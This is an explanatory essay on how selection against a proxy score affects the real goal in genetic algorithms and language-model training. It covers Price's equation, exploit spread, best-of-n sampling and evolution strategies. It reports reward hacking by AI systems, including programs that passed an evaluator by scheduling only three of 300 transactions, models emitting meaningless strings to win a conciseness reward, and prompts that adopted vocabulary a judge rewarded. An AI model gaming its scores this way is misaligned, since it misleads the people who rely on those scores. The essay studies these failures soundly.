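A genetic algorithm selects candidates by their score, so their performance on the goal changes only as a side effect. How much it changes, and in which direction, depends on which candidates in the current population have the most offspring. George Price published an equation for this change in 1970.

### Price's equation

Selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between offspring number and the trait, divided by the mean number of offspring. The covariance is positive if candidates with more offspring than average also tend to have more of the trait, and negative if they tend to have less. If *w* is a candidate's number of offspring and *z* is its goal value, meaning how well it achieves the goal, then

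change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w*

where Cov(*w*, *z*) is the mean of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two means.

Suppose four candidates have scores of 8, 4, 2 and 2 under proportionate selection. The table shows two possible sets of goal values for these candidates, which differ only for candidate A.

| Candidate | Score | Expected offspring | Goal value if A is a fair solution | Goal value if A is an exploit |
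|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average before selection | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Average after selection | 5.5 | – | 3.25 | 1.75 |

If A is a fair solution, the covariance is

(2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2)/4 − 1 × 3 = 0.25

The mean number of offspring is 1, so the average goal value rises by 0.25, even though the score ranks A above the better candidate B. If A is an exploit, the covariance is 1.75 − 2.25 = −0.5, so the average goal value falls by 0.5. The average score rises from 4 to 5.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the goal value rose or fell. Two-way tournaments would reduce the loss to 0.19 by giving A fewer offspring and B more.

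This form of the equation assumes that offspring have the same goal value as their parents. Price's full equation adds a term for the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by the number of offspring. If mutation and crossover lower the goal value by 0.3 on average, the gain of 0.25 becomes a loss of 0.05.

The equation is always true, but it doesn't predict the covariance in the next generation. If measuring the goal is slow or takes many resources, a designer could still measure it for a sample of candidates and estimate the covariance. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) treats a similar question as an open research problem: how to balance proxies that take few resources to compute against more accurate evaluations that take more, such as human judgement.

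### When proxy and goal rise together

Suppose that proxy and goal are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. Both then follow bell curves, and a candidate one standard deviation above average on the proxy is on average 0.6 standard deviations above average on the goal. If truncation selection keeps a share *p* of the candidates, the average proxy value of those it keeps is

φ(*t*) / *p*

standard deviations above the population's average. Here *t* is the cut-off and φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 and the height is 0.1755, so the average is about 1.75. Multiplying by 0.6 gives the average goal value.

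| Share kept | Mean proxy value | Mean goal value | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.23 |

Selecting on a proxy also improves the goal, though by less than it improves the proxy, and stricter selection improves the goal more. About one in ten of the candidates that score in the top 10% on the proxy are below average on the goal.

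The last column illustrates a mild form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Most people now quote the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here the proxy becomes a worse measure because the selected candidates have similar proxy values but differ widely on the goal. A designer who judges by the proxy will overestimate progress toward the goal. The next round of selection will also produce a smaller gain, unless mutation and crossover restore the variety in proxy values.

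The classifiers that Kramár and colleagues evolved fit this pattern. Their errors on new examples also decreased, but by less than on the validation set.

### What one exploit changes

The calculation assumes that the proxy and the goal are related in the same way even at the highest scores, where exploits appear. Suppose 199 of 200 candidates follow the same bell curves as before, and the last is an exploit with the highest proxy score and a goal value 3 standard deviations below average. The table shows the expected goal value of the parents that truncation selection keeps.

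| Parents kept | Mean goal value without the exploit | Mean goal value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.7 |

Stricter selection always helps when the exploit is absent, but when it is present, stricter selection helps only up to a point and then does harm, because the exploit makes up a growing share of the parents. The correlation between the proxy and the goal across the whole population would not reveal this. It is still about 0.5 if the exploit's proxy value is 4 standard deviations above average.

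Some algorithms *satisfice*, which means they accept a solution that is good enough instead of pushing the score as high as possible. Lehman suggests adapting them for evolutionary computation. In this example, keeping 20 parents instead of 2 would have a similar benefit, but the exploit would still be among the 20, and selection would continue in the next generation.

### How fast an exploit spreads

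Suppose an exploit beats every other candidate and its offspring inherit it perfectly. In a tournament of *k* candidates drawn with replacement, a non-exploiting candidate wins only if none of the *k* draws picks an exploit. If *q* is the non-exploiting share of the population, this has probability *q*^*k*, which is also the expected non-exploiting share of the next generation. Each further generation raises the share to the power *k* again, so after *t* generations it is

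*q*^(*k*^*t*)

With one exploit among 200 candidates, *q* starts at 0.995.

| Generation | Exploits under two-way tournaments | Exploits under four-way tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 72.3% |
| 6 | 27.4% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 72.3% | over 99.9% |

The exploit first spreads to more than half the population in generation 8 under two-way tournaments and in generation 4 under four-way tournaments. A designer who checks the best candidate would find it at once, but one who inspects a few random candidates would probably miss it for several generations, and by then nearly all the candidates would use it.

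The rule doesn't account for chance, which matters most at the start. With 200 two-way tournaments, there is a 13% chance that none includes the single exploit, compared with about 2% for four-way tournaments. If none does, the exploit disappears until mutation or crossover produces it again.

The rule also ignores damage from mutation and crossover. If only 80% of the offspring of candidates with the exploit inherit it, the exploit takes 12 generations to spread to more than half the population under two-way tournaments, and it eventually levels off at 75%. If fewer than half inherit it, it dies out unless new copies keep appearing. The rule doesn't account for other candidates acquiring the exploit independently, or for candidates without it improving enough to beat those that have it.

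*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how far exploits spread in 600 search runs in which a language model wrote the new candidates. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. Some programs scheduled only three, and the evaluator accepted them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

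The exploit also made one evolutionary method, AdaEvolve, appear to do 5.06 times as well as independent sampling, in which the language model writes each program from scratch. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02. These methods don't use simple tournaments, so the runs don't test the formula, but they show selection making many copies of an exploit.

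### Best-of-n sampling

Selection on a proxy can also do harm in a single round. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes *n* answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. The scoring program is often a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Best-of-*n* sampling is one tournament of size *n*, without offspring or mutation.

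The rule for tournaments therefore applies here too. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit that always gets the highest score, the chance that the user receives an exploit is 1 − 0.999^*n*. This chance is 1% for 10 answers, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Eight generations of two-way tournaments, with perfect copying, increase an exploit's share exactly as much as one best-of-256 round, because 2⁸ = 256. But best-of-n starts from the original model for every question, while a genetic algorithm carries the exploit into the next generation.

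*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines the effect of optimising against one reward model while a second stands in for human judgement. As optimisation increased, the first model's score kept rising, while the second's rose and then fell. This is called *overoptimisation*, and the table with one exploit among 200 candidates shows the same pattern.

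Later work found that the curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that describes four possibilities as *n* grows: quality may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An error in the score does no harm if it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

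Wahi also gives an upper limit on how far best-of-n can move a model's answers away from those it would normally give. *KL divergence* measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are the same. For best-of-n it is at most

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This limit rises only from 1.4 for 10 answers to 5.9 for 1,000, while the chance of returning the exploit in the example rises from 1% to 63%. Wahi therefore argues that distance from the original model alone cannot show which method is most vulnerable. A method may move far in a direction where the score is accurate, or move only a little and land on an exploit.

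Choosing a smaller *n* limits the damage to the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that treat exploitation as starting at a threshold and stop expanding the search before reaching it. The threshold is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising both before and after it.

Repeated selection can also raise a proxy without affecting the goal. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated search revised the instructions for a language model that looked for defects. A second model judged how well the first explained its decisions. One revision raised the pass rate for these explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. In the terms of Price's equation, the revision would have had many offspring, but the covariance between number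 of offspring and this part of the goal was about zero.

Many rounds of selection don't always achieve much more than one. Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, after removing the exploits they found. They gave each approach the same number of tokens, but writing a new program from scratch used about a sixth as many tokens as evolving one, so sampling got far more attempts. Evolution beat sampling by at most 5% in 11 of the 15 comparisons and did no better in one. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the budget while evolution had not, so larger budgets might have favoured evolution more.

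### Do evolution strategies exploit less?

Some kinds of selection may find fewer exploits than others. In September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues made such a claim for *evolution strategies*, a relative of genetic algorithms, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They used the method to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters, a job usually done with reinforcement learning. The paper's listing at the machine learning conference ICML still includes "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the method's advantages.

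Their version works like this:

1. The program makes *N* copies of the model and adds random noise to every parameter of each copy. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies.
2. Each copy answers the questions and receives a reward.
3. The program expresses each reward *Z* in standard deviations from the average of the group.
4. It moves the original model towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly.

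In symbols, with θ for the parameters, ε for the noise and α for the size of the step, the update is

θ ← θ + α × (*Z*₁ε₁ + *Z*₂ε₂ + … + *Z*_Nε_N) / *N*

Step 3 limits the effect of a single inflated reward, much as sigma scaling does. If 29 of 30 copies tie and one scores higher, the higher copy's *Z* is about 5.4, however large its lead.

They compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the current model write several answers to a question, then makes the words in the better-scoring answers more likely. Users often add a KL divergence penalty to keep the model close to the original.

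To test for reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. The reward measured only how concise an answer was, not whether it was right. The table shows the means and standard deviations over four runs of 1,000 iterations per setting, excluding any models that exploited the reward.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Exploits seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
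| GRPO | no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO | penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO | penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| Evolution strategies | noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| Evolution strategies | noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

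GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty was weak or absent, but a strong enough penalty stopped this. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without producing such strings, and their advantage is that they needed no penalty to avoid them.

The evidence is limited. The two settings for evolution strategies total eight runs, and if each run had a one-in-four chance of ending in an exploit, all eight would still avoid one about 10% of the time. The evidence also comes from only one model and one very incomplete reward. A forum post about the paper, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, mentions "a couple of examples" of reward hacking by evolution strategies, though far fewer than by reinforcement learning.

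Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO chooses each word at random, so every word is another chance to find an exploit, whereas each noisy copy of the model in evolution strategies always picks its most likely next word. The second is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward of many similar models, so an exploit that works only for very precise parameter values barely raises that average.

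In a simple example of how the averaging could help, the reward forms two bell-shaped hills along a single parameter, one for the intended solution and one for an exploit. The intended solution's hill has a height of 1 and is three times as wide as the noise. The exploit's hill is twice as high but only half as wide as the noise. Averaged over the noise, the reward is 0.95 at the top of the intended solution's hill and 0.89 at the top of the exploit's, so selection favors the intended solution. If the exploit's hill were as wide as the other, its average would be 1.90 and selection would favor the exploit.

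People who replied to the forum post doubted that exploits are usually narrow. One pointed out that evolution strategies estimate the same gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) as reinforcement learning, and would be surprised if the two differed much in reward hacking. Another accepted that noise favours wider hills but saw no reason for exploits to be more brittle than honest solutions. They suggested measuring how quickly the reward falls around a known exploit to test the explanation directly.

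Several exploits from other searches still worked after small changes. A tall pole still falls over if it is slightly shorter, and a memory policy that keeps every token scores the same however it ranks them. These are evolved bodies and programs rather than the parameters of a language model, but they count against any general rule that exploits are fragile.

### What drifts when the score ignores it

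Two later papers examined side effects of evolution strategies, though neither tested reward hacking. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the two methods' results as within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other, but on the arithmetic task Countdown, the smaller of the two models scored 15.2% with evolution strategies and 37.6% with GRPO. For the same model and task, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% with evolution strategies, but no more than 14.9% with GRPO and its variants. The two groups' Countdown results therefore differ mostly in how well GRPO worked.

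Abdi and colleagues also tested one model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning that the reward did not measure, while training it on Countdown. With evolution strategies, the model's HellaSwag accuracy kept falling even after its performance on Countdown had stopped improving, and ended about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain this as random drift. If a parameter has no effect on the reward, the rewards are unrelated to the noise in that parameter, but with only 30 copies the weighted noise seldom cancels exactly. Each update therefore moves the parameter by a random amount with a variance of α²/*N*. Over *T* updates and *d* such parameters, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

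α²*dT* / *N*

Hoy and colleagues used a model with about 4 billion parameters, α = 0.00075 and *N* = 30. If no parameter mattered, the formula would predict a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement looks like drift. GRPO moved the model by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same stages of training.

Traits with no connection to the score can still become more or less common by chance, as in genetic drift. In Price's equation, the expected covariance between such a trait and the number of offspring is zero, but in a small population the actual covariance is seldom exactly zero. A larger population reduces the drift but requires more evaluations.

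The drift harmed only some of the model's other skills. After training on four tasks in turn with evolution strategies, the model scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 2.2 points higher on following instructions. With GRPO, it scored 0.8 points higher on MMLU and 1.3 points lower on following instructions.

Hoy and colleagues also checked the KL divergence. On the first task, evolution strategies changed the model's answers slightly less than GRPO did, broadly as Qiu and colleagues had found. But in later training, evolution strategies changed the answers on other tasks much more than GRPO did. For example, training on mathematics produced a KL divergence on chemistry of 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. They conclude that the KL divergence advantage of evolution strategies is "not universal".

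### A simulated population of models

Selection also acts on language models as a group, because developers build new models from those that did well on tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process with an imperfect test as the proxy. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models reproduce according to their test scores alone. Eicher relates the gap between a belief's test score and its true value to Goodhart's law.

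In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between test score and true value and ran 50 simulations for each setting. The final test scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, too close to tell the populations apart by score alone. The final true value, however, rose from about zero with no correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation.

Another version starts with benign, neutral and harmful clusters of beliefs. On average, benign and harmful beliefs do equally well on the test and neutral ones do worse, so selection removes neutral beliefs but doesn't separate harmful from benign ones. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs did well on the test but had negative true value. The 32% isn't directly comparable to the 10%, because it also includes beliefs from the other clusters. If the remaining 90% were split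 evenly between benign and neutral beliefs, removing every neutral one would raise the harmful cluster's share only to 18%.

Selection pressure had little effect on the final true value in these versions, because without mutation the populations soon ran out of variety. When Eicher added mutation, the strongest selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value was slightly lower than with the weakest selection (−0.083 compared with −0.058).

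Eicher then let the test change over time. Updating the questions to target common harmful beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell. Improving the correlation between test score and true value reduced the share of harmful beliefs that did well on the test, but also lowered the average test score. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value and reduced that share without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The distributions are invented and the beliefs act independently, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many real models would pass a test while being harmful.
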